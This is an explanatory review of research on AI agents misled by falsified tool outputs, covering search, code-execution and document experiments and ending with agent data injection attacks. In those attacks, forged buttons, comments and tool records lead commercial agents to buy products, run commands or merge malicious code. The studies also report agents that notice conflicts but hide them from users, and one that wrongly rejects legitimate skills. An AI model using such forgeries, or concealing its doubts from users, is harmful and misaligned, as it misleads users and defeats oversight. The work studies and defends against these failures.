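If plausibility drives acceptance, agents should adopt a believable falsehood more often than an absurd one. The search test supports this.

| Planted answer | Example for the chancellor of Germany | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and easy to confuse with the correct answer | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented name or implausible number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
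| Correct answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The adoption rates may partly reflect old training data rather than the falsified tool output. Many of the confusable answers had once been correct, so a model might have answered "Olaf Scholz" even if the search tool had never mentioned him. The override rate largely avoids this problem because it covers only questions the model normally answered correctly by itself. The three conditions rank in the same order on both measures.

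Agents adopted invented answers about three times as often as unrelated real ones. A format check rules out "11" but not an invented name. An unfamiliar name is also weak evidence of an error, because a model may never have come across a newly elected politician. However, the 36.9% is an average over quite different items. Yang and colleagues invented names that followed real naming conventions, but for numbers they used extreme values, such as 54543 in place of the year 1971.

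In arithmetic, the sign of a false result affected adoption much more than the size of the error. Agents adopted 35.5% of the small errors and 24.5% of the large ones, although a large error could make the result 100 times too big. Among the small errors, they adopted 56.3% of the results that kept the correct sign and only 14.7% of those that reversed it. The 35.5% average therefore understates how often agents accepted the most plausible errors.

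This is probably because a model can work out the sign without doing the calculation. The product of two positive numbers can't be negative, but checking whether 637.1 × 48.3 is about 30,772 or 36,926 takes some arithmetic. The type of calculation had a similar effect. Agents adopted 13.0% of small errors in addition and 57.1% in logarithms, which are much harder to estimate. Agents seem more likely to adopt a false value when it passes the tests they can easily apply. Zeng and colleagues' false routes worked on drivers for the same reason.

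Gemini-3.7-flash adopted 8.3% of the small arithmetic errors and 0.7% of the large ones, while GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4% and 54.7%. Making the error far more obvious therefore had little effect on GPT-5.4-nano.

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker effect of plausibility. It tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on 542 factual questions and controlled whether the tool's answer was true. Some false answers were close to the truth, while others were of the same type but came from a different period or country, so neither kind was as easy to reject as "11" when the question asks for a chancellor. The four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answers at rates that did not differ significantly between the two kinds. But when their own answers were also wrong, all five models repeated the distant falsehoods less often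 than the close ones.

### When it is reasonable to trust the tool

A useful tool has to be able to correct the model, so a high adoption rate is not necessarily a fault. For six of the models in Yang and colleagues' study, genuine search results raised the share of correct answers from about 53% to 94%.

A conflict also doesn't show that the tool is at fault. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists misuse by the model among the causes, including choosing the wrong tool, passing it the wrong arguments and misreading its output. If the agent converting the euro invoice mistakenly asks for the rate to pounds, the tool will correctly return a rate that doesn't match the one the agent expects.

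The override rate is more informative because it shows how often a false output replaced an answer the model could get right. It is most convincing on questions whose answers never change, where it was still 53.9%, so deference to newer information can't explain the whole result. On one such question, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched after seeing altered search results to Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 without orbiting.

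When an answer can change over time, a model that is right may be unable to tell whether its answer is still current. Some correct answers may also be guesses. In an extra test, Yang and colleagues gave seven models multiple-choice questions about long documents, each with a false report on the document from a sub-agent. The override rate was 91.9%. Without the report, the models answered 40.3% of the questions correctly, while random choices among the four options would have scored 25%. In the summary test, the models could not have learned about the newest papers in training, but a title sometimes gives away the main finding. One paper's title states that ticklishness is a widespread and culturally shared experience. A model that gives up a guess when it receives a report on the document behaves sensibly, even if the report turns out to be false.

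Even a confident model can have good reason to defer to a tool. Suppose a model solves 93.6% of arithmetic problems unaided, as GPT-5.4-nano did, and a code executor is wrong once in 1,000 runs. If their errors are independent, then in 100,000 problems the executor will be right and the model wrong about 6,394 times, and the reverse will happen about 94 times. The executor is therefore the correct one in more than 98% of the cases where only one of them is right. An agent that always trusts the executor would do very well in ordinary use but fail every problem in this experiment, because the executor's output is always false.

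This calculation doesn't justify every override, because it uses only the average reliability of the two sources. It leaves out strong evidence that a particular output is wrong, such as a negative product of two positive numbers. An agent that doubts an output can also try another calculation or tell the user about its doubts.

Varlamov and colleagues measured deference to true and false tool outputs separately. They first asked each model for its best answer without a tool, then gave it a true or false tool output. When only the tool was right, the four instruction-trained models followed it 86.0% to 93.1% of the time. When only the model was right, it kept its answer 6.5% to 17.1% of the time. When both were wrong, the models repeated the tool's false output in 78.4% to 86.0% of cases. So when the models had no correct answer of their own, they were only slightly more likely to follow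 a true output than a false one.

The same models handled an obvious failure much better, declining to answer in 73.9% to 99.5% of cases when the tool reported that its service was unavailable. The models in this experiment are small and non-commercial. A model with 70 billion parameters kept its correct answer in 21% of conflicts, but it declined to answer after only 44% of tool failures.

Agents may be better at resisting false tool outputs when they have a source that the tool cannot alter. *ToolGate* (2026) examines agents that answer questions about images and can call tools to analyse them. When the agent's answer before the call was correct and the tool's output was wrong, the agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). The agent could compare the output with the original image, but the tasks differ too much from the search questions to show that this explains the lower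 rate.

### Noticing a problem without reporting it

An agent that adopts a falsehood may have noticed nothing wrong, or it may have had doubts and adopted it anyway. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of doubt in what the agents did before answering. Agents often made more tool calls when the outputs were false than when they were true. The increase was clearest with the code executor, where it occurred in nearly every model.

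Extra calls alone did not reveal the error, because the software used the same factor throughout a problem and rerunning a program produced the same wrong number. An agent could have done an active test, like the one on the water tank, by running a program that printed the number 1. A factor of 1.2 would have changed the output to 1.2, and the agent would have known that the executor was unreliable.

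The reasoning that models write before their final answers gives more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues used a language model to check this text in runs where the agent had adopted a plausible falsehood. The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned a conflict or the correct value.

| Model | Conflict, search | Correct value, search | Conflict, code | Correct value, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
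| Qwen3-235B-Think | 59.3% | 28.5% | 96.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 49.9% | 17.6% | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 9.4% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |

Qwen3-30B-Think adopted a false calculation in 355 runs. The correct value appeared in its reasoning in 259 of them, but none of the 355 final answers included a warning that the tool might be wrong. The drivers in Zeng and colleagues' simulator likewise kept following the app after noticing the lost signal.

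The low rates for the GPT models don't show that they detected fewer conflicts, because OpenAI and Google provide only summaries of their models' reasoning, which may leave out a passing doubt, while the Qwen models provide their full reasoning. Gemini-3.7-flash had readable summaries for only five of the 75 runs in which it adopted a false calculation. The Qwen rates may be too high, because "conflict" included remarks about rounding and formatting, and any mention of the correct value, even if the model went on to reject it. In a check against human labels on search runs, about one in six of the conflicts that the grading model reported was a false positive.

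Agents warned the user in 4.2% of their final answers across all the search and code runs in which they adopted a falsehood, including the less plausible falsehoods. Most of these warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in 53.3% of its search answers. Without that model, the overall rate was 1.5%. Varlamov and colleagues had two people examine 120 answers that their models gave after a false tool output. None acknowledged that the tool and the model disagreed, which puts the true rate of acknowledgment below about 3%.

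Failing to disclose a disagreement is a separate problem from choosing the wrong value. An agent may have good reason to prefer the executor's number to its own, but it can still tell the user that the two differed. In 100 conflict scenarios, Varlamov and colleagues found that human annotators generally preferred answers that disclosed the disagreement. The prompts in both studies asked for a short final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged models from adding a caveat, although Muse-Glimmer-30B gave warnings despite the format.

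### What a probe can detect inside a model

A model may compute information that it leaves out of its written reasoning. Researchers can look for this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. Yang and colleagues recorded the activations of three open models just after the code executor returned its first result, before the model wrote anything more. They trained a probe on each model to distinguish true results from false ones.

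Yang and colleagues used only runs in which the model went on to accept the result, true or false, so the models' final behaviour was the same in both groups. The probes still separated false results from true ones almost perfectly, with scores of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. The score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen false result as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would give 0.5. They tested each probe on problems that were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised the answers.

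The result shows that the activations contain enough information to separate true from false outputs, so a lack of information can't explain why the models accept false calculations. But a probe can find information that the model never uses. The researchers trained the probe with labels showing which results were false, and the model had no such labels. Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the models by adding the difference between the activations for true and false outputs back into them, with mixed results.

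The probe may also rely partly on easy clues. The false results included large errors and reversed signs, and Yang and colleagues don't report separate scores for small errors with the correct sign. The two groups also contained different mixes of problems, because models accept false logarithms more often than false sums. In the small-error test, Gemma-4-31B accepted no false sums or remainders. A probe could therefore do somewhat better than chance by recognising the type of problem. This can't explain a score close to 1, since the true results included the difficult problems too.

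These experiments are also limited because the models could often do the calculations themselves. While processing "637.1 × 48.3", a network may compute a rough answer that differs from the executor's output, and a probe can detect the mismatch. A model that has never seen today's exchange rate has no internal value to compare with the tool's output, so a probe that works for arithmetic may fail on a false rate of 1.19 dollars to the euro. Yang and colleagues did not test probes on search results.

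Varlamov and colleagues examined the internal representations of models answering factual questions. In two of four model families, the model's own correct answer ranked near the top of the candidates even as the model followed a false tool output, so the knowledge was still available when it gave the wrong answer. The same probe did not find this in the other two families.

### The same number from a tool and from a user

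Yang and colleagues also tested whether agents trust a falsehood more when it comes from a tool. They gave six models the same kinds of false content as tool output, as information from the user, and as text in the prompt under the heading "Context".

| Content | From the tool | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
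| Calculation results | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source of the false input made a large difference only for calculations. The models adopted a false number from the code executor in 40.2% of runs but almost always rejected one from the user. On problems they could solve unaided, the adoption rates were 39.4% for the code executor and 0.2% for the user.

The conditions differed in more than the source of the false number, so the results don't establish that models trust tools far more than people. With the executor, the prompt told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. The agent wrote a suitable program and received what looked like the program's output. In the other two conditions, the model had no executor and received only a number, so it had more reason to work out the answer itself. A fairer comparison would give the model an executor in every condition and change only the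 source of the false number.

Models adopted false search passages from a user about as often as those from a tool, which also counts against a general preference for tools. Whether the information came from a user or a tool mattered much more for arithmetic, perhaps because a model can redo a calculation from the numbers in the question but can only recall who holds an office.

Varlamov and colleagues presented the same value either as a tool output or as a retrieved passage. Two of their five models repeated false values less often when they came in a passage, by 11 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 35 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other three showed no clear difference. Llama also followed correct values 12 points less often when they came in a passage, so it relied less on passages in general and was no better at recognising errors. Qwen's drop for correct values was 25 points,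 smaller than its drop for false ones.

These differences limit what we can predict about agents from experiments with supplied passages, such as *ClashEval*. To find out whether the invoice agent would accept a rate of 1.19, a developer has to return that rate through the agent's own lookup tool, because typing it into the prompt could produce a very different result.

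## Experiments with searches and tasks of many steps

Yang and colleagues' software falsified every search result, so an agent gained nothing by searching again. On the open web, an agent can usually also reach true pages. If deception gets harder as the target asks more questions, an agent that can keep searching should often find pages that contradict the false ones. Researchers have tested this in artificial webs, in a saved citation database and in multi-step question answering, and their results conflict.

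### One false article among thousands

For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial internets containing 77 websites and 15,476 articles in total. GPT-5 generated the sites, laws, companies and events, so a model had to answer from what it read. They also removed any question that GPT-5 answered correctly without searching in at least two of four attempts, which left 587 questions.

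An agent could run searches and open any article in full. Each search returned ten titles with short extracts, and the agent could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. In half the runs, the software placed one false article at the top of the first search's results and left all the true articles available. The prompt warned that articles might contain errors or fabrications and told the agent to compare sources when possible.

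One question was about the maximum penalty, under an invented law, for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles on separate sites gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a nonexistent compliance review, and claimed that $2.5 million came from an earlier draft of the law. In a typical failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

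| Model | Correct without the false article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two smallest models failed almost every question in both conditions, so the finding depends on the other four, which are all from OpenAI and were released no later than August 2025.

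The agents hardly searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with it and 6.45 without it. Reading more articles did not always help, since in some runs GPT-5 opened five or six, including true ones, and still answered $8.7 million. The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply, so for all four models it became a worse indicator of whether an answer was right.

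People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. This shows that the true answers could be found, but it is a weak comparison with the models because the sample was 50 questions from one of the four webs. The same person also apparently answered each question twice, once with the false article and once without, and may have remembered the earlier answer.

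### False passages in a fact-checking task

Zhan and colleagues implemented "Man-in-the-Tool" with a program called Potemkin, which changes part of a tool's output before the agent receives it. The genuine material comes from saved copies, so every agent works from the same data. The main experiments consisted of about 11,000 runs on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make up to ten tool calls per task.

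In one group of tests, agents judged 150 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with known verdicts. Potemkin replaced one, three or five of every ten search passages with false ones. Zhan and colleagues measured the "drift rate", the share of wrong verdicts, excluding runs in which the agent declined to decide.

Without false passages, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8% and five to 57.9%. The first false passage therefore caused most of the increase, even though the other nine passages were genuine. Error rates varied widely between models. With one false passage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29.3% of verdicts wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got 71.1% wrong.

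The style of the false passages also made a difference. Passages written like neutral news agency reports produced wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and statistics and 36.9% for vague, informal rumours. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to training, which may teach models to distrust text that is obviously meant to persuade but not plain statements of fact, though they did not test this explanation. Alternatively, invented citations and statistics may give a model more details to doubt.

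A further test used pairs of claims that differed only in how confident they sounded, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of cautiously worded true claims and 6.8% of confidently worded ones. Wording made little difference to false claims, with error rates of 43.1% for cautious wording and 45.7% for confident wording. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Punishment of Honesty" and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it. But the percentages for each model imply groups of only about 15 claims, so the difference for true claims is roughly ten errors against five, which could easily be chance. That difference also came entirely from Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-72B showed a small one in the opposite direction.

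### Citations that lead in a circle

Potemkin can also waste an agent's time. In other tests, agents wrote literature reviews using 9,878 real papers and their references, saved from the database Semantic Scholar. Potemkin added invented papers that cited one another in circles of two, three or five. For a review of work on Adam, a method for training neural networks, the search tool returned an invented survey with 450 citations. Its references led to other invented papers and then back to the survey.

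Agents opened at least one invented paper in 59.1% of runs, with rates from 5.6% for Llama-3-70B to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. Llama both opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8, so its low rate does not show that it recognized the trap. Agents that entered the trap spent about 55% of their lookups on invented papers, and the length of the circle made almost no difference.

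Zhan and colleagues' description of agents collapsing into "infinite loops" is stronger than their breakdown of 2,308 runs supports. Agents returned to invented papers at least twice in only 0.9% of runs and once in 30.6%. In another 27.0%, they accepted an invented paper without returning to any. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B confidently cited the invented survey in their reviews. Many of these failures therefore look much like accepting a false search result.

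### Are the two weaknesses separate?

Zhan and colleagues argue that resisting false content and avoiding traps are separate abilities, so testing an agent for one gives no assurance about the other. They report that the models' rankings reverse between the two tests. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with false passages and also entered fewer traps than any model except Llama, which barely used the tools. Qwen2.5-72B did worst on both tests.

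They also trained a simple classifier to predict wrong verdicts from features such as writing style and hedging, then used it to predict which agents would enter traps. It scored 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier trained on traps and used to predict wrong verdicts scored 0.58. This shows that different features predict the two failures. Finding out whether a model that is good at avoiding one is also good at avoiding the other would require comparing many models.

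Zhan and colleagues repeated the tests on five newer models, with about 100 scenarios each.

| Model | Wrong verdicts with five false passages in ten | Runs that entered a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest traps, which again counts against a reversal. The change over time supports the claim better. The average rate of wrong verdicts fell from 58.4% in the older models to 42.5% in the newer ones, while trap entry did not improve. Claude's entry rate rose from 25.3% for version 3.5 to 58.0% for version 4.6. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote its review without following any references. When it did follow them, it entered a trap in 50.9% of runs, so some of the rise may be only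 because the newer model uses its tools more. The two abilities may be partly separate, but ten models are too few to show that they are unrelated.

### One altered result in a successful run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports much more favourable results. The experiment began with successful agent runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The researchers altered one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with all later tool outputs unaltered. They did this 3,175 times, using three models and six kinds of alteration.

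Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. In 54.8% of all judged runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, and in about 33% they recovered and acknowledged the problem. The choice of model had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 71% to 78%. The kind of alteration mainly affected whether the agent noticed it. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when it was fluent but wrong.

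A silent recovery gives the user a correct answer but can leave the source of the error unfixed. Suppose the invoice agent first finds a rate of 1.19 dollars to the euro, then finds the correct rate of 1.14 and uses it without mentioning the discrepancy. The invoice is correct, but nobody learns that the first rate service is faulty, and the next invoice may rely on it.

Starting from successful runs makes recovery look more common, because it leaves out questions that the model could not answer anyway. This explains only part of the gap with the artificial webs. GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions on the artificial webs correctly without the false article. It kept only about 28% of those correct answers when the article was present, even if we assume that every question it got right with the article was one it also got right without it.

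### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in whether later sources are accurate. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested this by giving the small model Qwen2.5-7B the same 300 HotpotQA questions and changing only what its search tool returned. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one.

| Search results | Score |
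|---|---|
| Normal | 44.8 |
| One wrong page, then normal results | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Wrong pages on related subjects throughout | 9.5 |

After one wrong page, the model recovered most of its accuracy. When every page was wrong, it did worse than with no evidence. The wrong pages were real Wikipedia pages about related subjects, so unlike an invented article, they did not necessarily contradict the correct answer.

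In the same study, GPT-4o scored 52.7 on HotpotQA without any evidence and 65.8 with normal search results, which shows how memory could help an agent recover. An agent that gets a false page about a real film may remember the true facts, but it cannot remember a law that GPT-5 invented for an experiment.

The artificial webs had thousands of accurate sources, so having such sources available later in a search is not enough for an agent to catch a false input. It also seems to matter whether the task requires another search that could expose the error. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and an altered result names the wrong director. The agent still has to look up that person, and an accurate page may list films that don't include the one in the question. The false article about the $8.7 million penalty answered the whole question, so the agent had no need to search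 further.

*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, tests newer models for this kind of shortcut. In one task, the agent has to find which supplier had a valid safety certificate and delivered all its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to work it out from certificates and delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. In half the runs, the researchers added one false document that directly named another supplier.

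| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

A fifth model, Qwen3-32B, solved only 13.0% of the tasks even without the false document.

GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches when the false document was present and 7.1 when it was not. With the false document, it found at least one true record in every run, but it found a complete set in only 16 of 100 runs, compared with 45 without it. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer directly, its score with the false document rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. When they gave it all the records at the start, it scored 91 with the false document present. GPT-5.4 could usually resolve the conflict once it had the evidence, but it often stopped searching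 before it had collected it.

A formula from *DRNOISE* shows how much early stopping can cost. Suppose an agent needs *m* more steps to reach a record that disproves the false answer, and at each step it stops with probability *s*. If it always answers correctly after reaching the record and gives the false answer otherwise, the probability of a false answer is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

If the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each of three steps, it gives the false answer 49% of the time. It could still score perfectly in a test without the false document, because nothing would cause it to stop early.

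Shah and Ozgur suspected that agents trusted the false article because it was at the top of the results, but they never tested other positions. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, where they mixed false documents into real web search results for agents that write long research reports. A single false document raised the share of reports that endorsed its conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. In a separate test, the share was 66.2% when false documents were near the top of the results, 65.5% when spread out and 64.5% when near the bottom. Position therefore made little difference, although it could matter more for an agent that opens only the first page.

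The timing of the document had a larger effect. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the document before starting their research and in 44.2% when they received it during the research. The rate was much higher when they received it just before writing the report, which left little chance for another source to contradict it.

The documents that misled these agents could be recognised as false. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models had all classified as misleading when asked to check them with a search tool. Three of those models also ran the research agents that adopted the false conclusions. Models seem to find it easier to check a claim when that is their whole task.

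The choice of model can matter as much as the design. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes tests in which agents recommended add-ons, called skills, for other AI agents. In ten cases involving the agent platform OpenClaw, three false web pages gave matching accounts of an invented skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to recommend it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and supplied the installation command. But Claude also had a false rejection rate of 80% in OpenClaw scenarios without planted pages, though it made no false rejections in 11 similar checks outside OpenClaw. An experiment that used only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of agents in general.

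### Recovery in other recent tests

Other 2026 experiments found less recovery than *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced tool faults into 2,100 runs of four agents. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26%. Partial data misled them most, with up to 38% of runs ending in a confident wrong answer, while agents that met an outright refusal tended to admit failure. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), which covers multi-turn scientific problems, 82.9% of the errors that spread beyond the turn where they began were still present at the end. That figure excludes errors that the agent contained at once, so it overstates how often errors persist overall.

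Agents that notice a problem do not always fix it. *RITE* (2026) tested online shopping systems with errors that produced no error message, and the models noticed them in only 21% to 34% of cases. In 57.8% of the runs where the agent noticed, the latest data from the affected tool still contained the false value. Among such runs, the recovery score was 0.655 when the agent called that tool again and 0.387 when it did not. This difference is consistent with the idea that calling the tool again helps, but the agents chose when to do so, and those cases may also have been easier.

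*AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered inputs but had succeeded with the original ones. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. Since the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often noticing a problem leads to success.

More reasoning does not consistently help. Kaynar and colleagues found that confident wrong answers became 8.3 percentage points more common when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning. But in the 1,920 trials of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), models trained to reason at length noticed fewer faults than related models without that training. The models trained to reason took more action in response to faults but did not recover from them more often overall.

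Whether an agent admits an error depends on the model and on whether the agent works with a plan. On one set of tasks in *SecondChance* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol told the user about an error in 74% of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6%. With a plan, six models told the user in more than 60% of their runs, but one of them, gpt-oss-20b, corrected none of the errors. The errors included unwanted changes to a customer's phone line, so the results concern admitting errors in general and may not apply to false tool outputs.

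### What artificial webs and saved databases leave out

A model may already know that a government site on the real web is usually more reliable than an anonymous blog, but every publisher in an artificial web is new to it. Shah and Ozgur also made each site either clearly reliable or clearly unreliable, because models struggled in pilot tests with sites in between, and the real web has many of those. The artificial articles contained only text and may have been more uniform in style than real ones, so an agent had fewer clues from layout, images or writing quality.

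The agents in Potemkin searched a saved citation database and could only use tools whose results the program controlled. They could not check whether a paper existed by looking on the publisher's site or writing to its authors, as a researcher could. The database also had gaps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that it could not find the original paper on Adam, one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Its absence may have made the invented survey look more useful than it would in a complete database.

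In the experiments, Shah and Ozgur's software placed the false article at the top of the results, whereas a real attacker has to get a page past a search engine's ranking and spam filters. But a real attacker can publish the same falsehood on dozens of sites, which would fool an agent that trusts any claim several pages agree on. Trusting such claims would usually have worked in the artificial webs, because the true answer appeared in several articles and the false one typically in only one.

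## Demonstrations on commercial agents with forged data

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers controlled the tool outputs. A real attacker usually has much less access, perhaps only an account that can post a product review or send an email. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such limited access is enough to mislead commercial agents. In an attack they call agent data injection, they wrote text that imitated records produced by the system itself, such as the name of a comment's author, and several of the agents acted on it.

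### Fields that the system vouches for

Suppose the invoice agent has to pay a supplier, and its user has told it to take bank details only from the supplier's own emails. The email tool returns each message as a record with labelled fields. Choi and colleagues call the sender's name trusted data because the mail service fills it in, while the subject and body are untrusted because whoever wrote the email, possibly an attacker, can put anything there. Trusted data also includes the identifiers that an agent's software gives to buttons on a web page, and the record in the agent's history of which tools ran and what they returned.

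Punctuation and labels mark where each field begins and ends. Ordinary software reads them with a parser, a program that applies fixed rules. If the body of an email contains punctuation that could end the field, the tool marks it as ordinary text so that the parser doesn't end the field there. Even if a stranger's email contains a complete imitation of a message from the supplier, the parser still treats it all as a single email from the stranger.

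A language model gets the same record as a sequence of tokens and has to infer the boundaries from patterns it learned in training, so it may mistake the imitation for a second, genuine email from the supplier. The punctuation doesn't have to be exact, because the model has no fixed rule that rejects small errors. A format check would not help, since the tool's output is still a valid record with text in its body field.

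### The agent keeps to the user's task

Choi and colleagues express the difference from instruction injection in two formulas. Let *M* be the model, *I* its instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the text that the attacker puts into *U*. A successful instruction injection makes the model respond almost as if *A* were part of its instructions:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

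Successful forged data makes it respond almost as if *A* were part of the trusted data:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*).

With forged data, the invoice agent pays the correct invoice but sends the money to the wrong account. Someone who reviewed its actions would see it doing what the user asked. An instruction injection might instead make the agent abandon the invoice and forward the user's emails to a stranger.

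### Three demonstrations

The first demonstration used agents that operate a web browser. Their software turns a page into a list of elements, each with an identifier, and keeps a separate map from the identifiers to the real buttons. The model reads the list and chooses an identifier to click. Choi and colleagues asked the agents to summarise the reviews on a test shopping page. One review contained text that looked like a "Read More" button but had the identifier of the purchase button. An agent that clicked it to read the rest of the review bought the product.

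The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three numbered the elements in order, so the researchers could predict the identifier they needed. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers.

The map from identifiers to buttons was correct throughout, and the software clicked the button that matched the model's chosen identifier. But the model never saw the map and had chosen the identifier from a forged entry. If the model also had to state the label it expected, the software could compare that label, "Read More", with the real button's label, "Buy Now", and stop before clicking. Choi and colleagues did not test this check.

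The other two demonstrations used the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In one, the user asked the agent to apply a fix that a project's maintainer had suggested in a public discussion on GitHub. An attacker had posted a comment containing text made to look like a separate comment, in which a maintainer recommended a command. The agents took the command for the maintainer's fix and ran it on the user's computer. This forged data did contain a command, but the agents ran it because the user had asked them to apply the maintainer's fix.

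In the last demonstration, the user asked each agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it looked good. The attacker's description of the change contained text imitating an earlier tool call and its harmless-looking result. The agents treated the code as already inspected and merged the real change, which was malicious.

All three coding agents ask for approval before running commands by default. In one example, Claude Code's request described the software to be installed as "suggested by maintainer", so the user would have had to open the discussion to discover the forgery. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the site without naming the button. *Agent Data Injection*, an account by the IT company FPT IS based partly on a longer post by Choi, instead describes the user approving a plan before the agent reads the page. The plan could not mention the purchase because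 the agent had not yet read the page that led to it.

According to FPT IS, the researchers reported the attack to the vendors in January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out in July. Choi told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack was valid but that his team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

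### How often models misread the records

Choi and colleagues do not give success rates for the demonstrations on products. They measured success in a separate test, in which they gave six models tool outputs containing forged text and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment. The outputs were either JSON or lists of web page elements. The table shows the share of attacks in which the model returned the forged data.

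| Model | JSON | Web page elements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Attack success rates ranged from 31.3% to 43.3% for JSON and from 33.3% to 100.0% for web pages. Real web agents do not mark imitated punctuation as ordinary text, so the forged web elements could copy the genuine format exactly, which may explain some of the higher rates. The web percentages could come from as few as 15 attacks per model, in which case the 95% confidence interval for a rate of 33.3% would be about 12% to 62%.

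Forgeries worked better when they looked more like real records. In JSON, a complete false record succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11.8–20.0% for stray false fields. Exact punctuation mattered less in JSON, where forgeries with various kinds of incorrect punctuation succeeded 35.8–43.3% of the time with GPT-5.2. On web pages, however, incorrect punctuation lowered the success rate from 100% to 20.0–53.3%.

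### Why defences against hidden commands miss forged data

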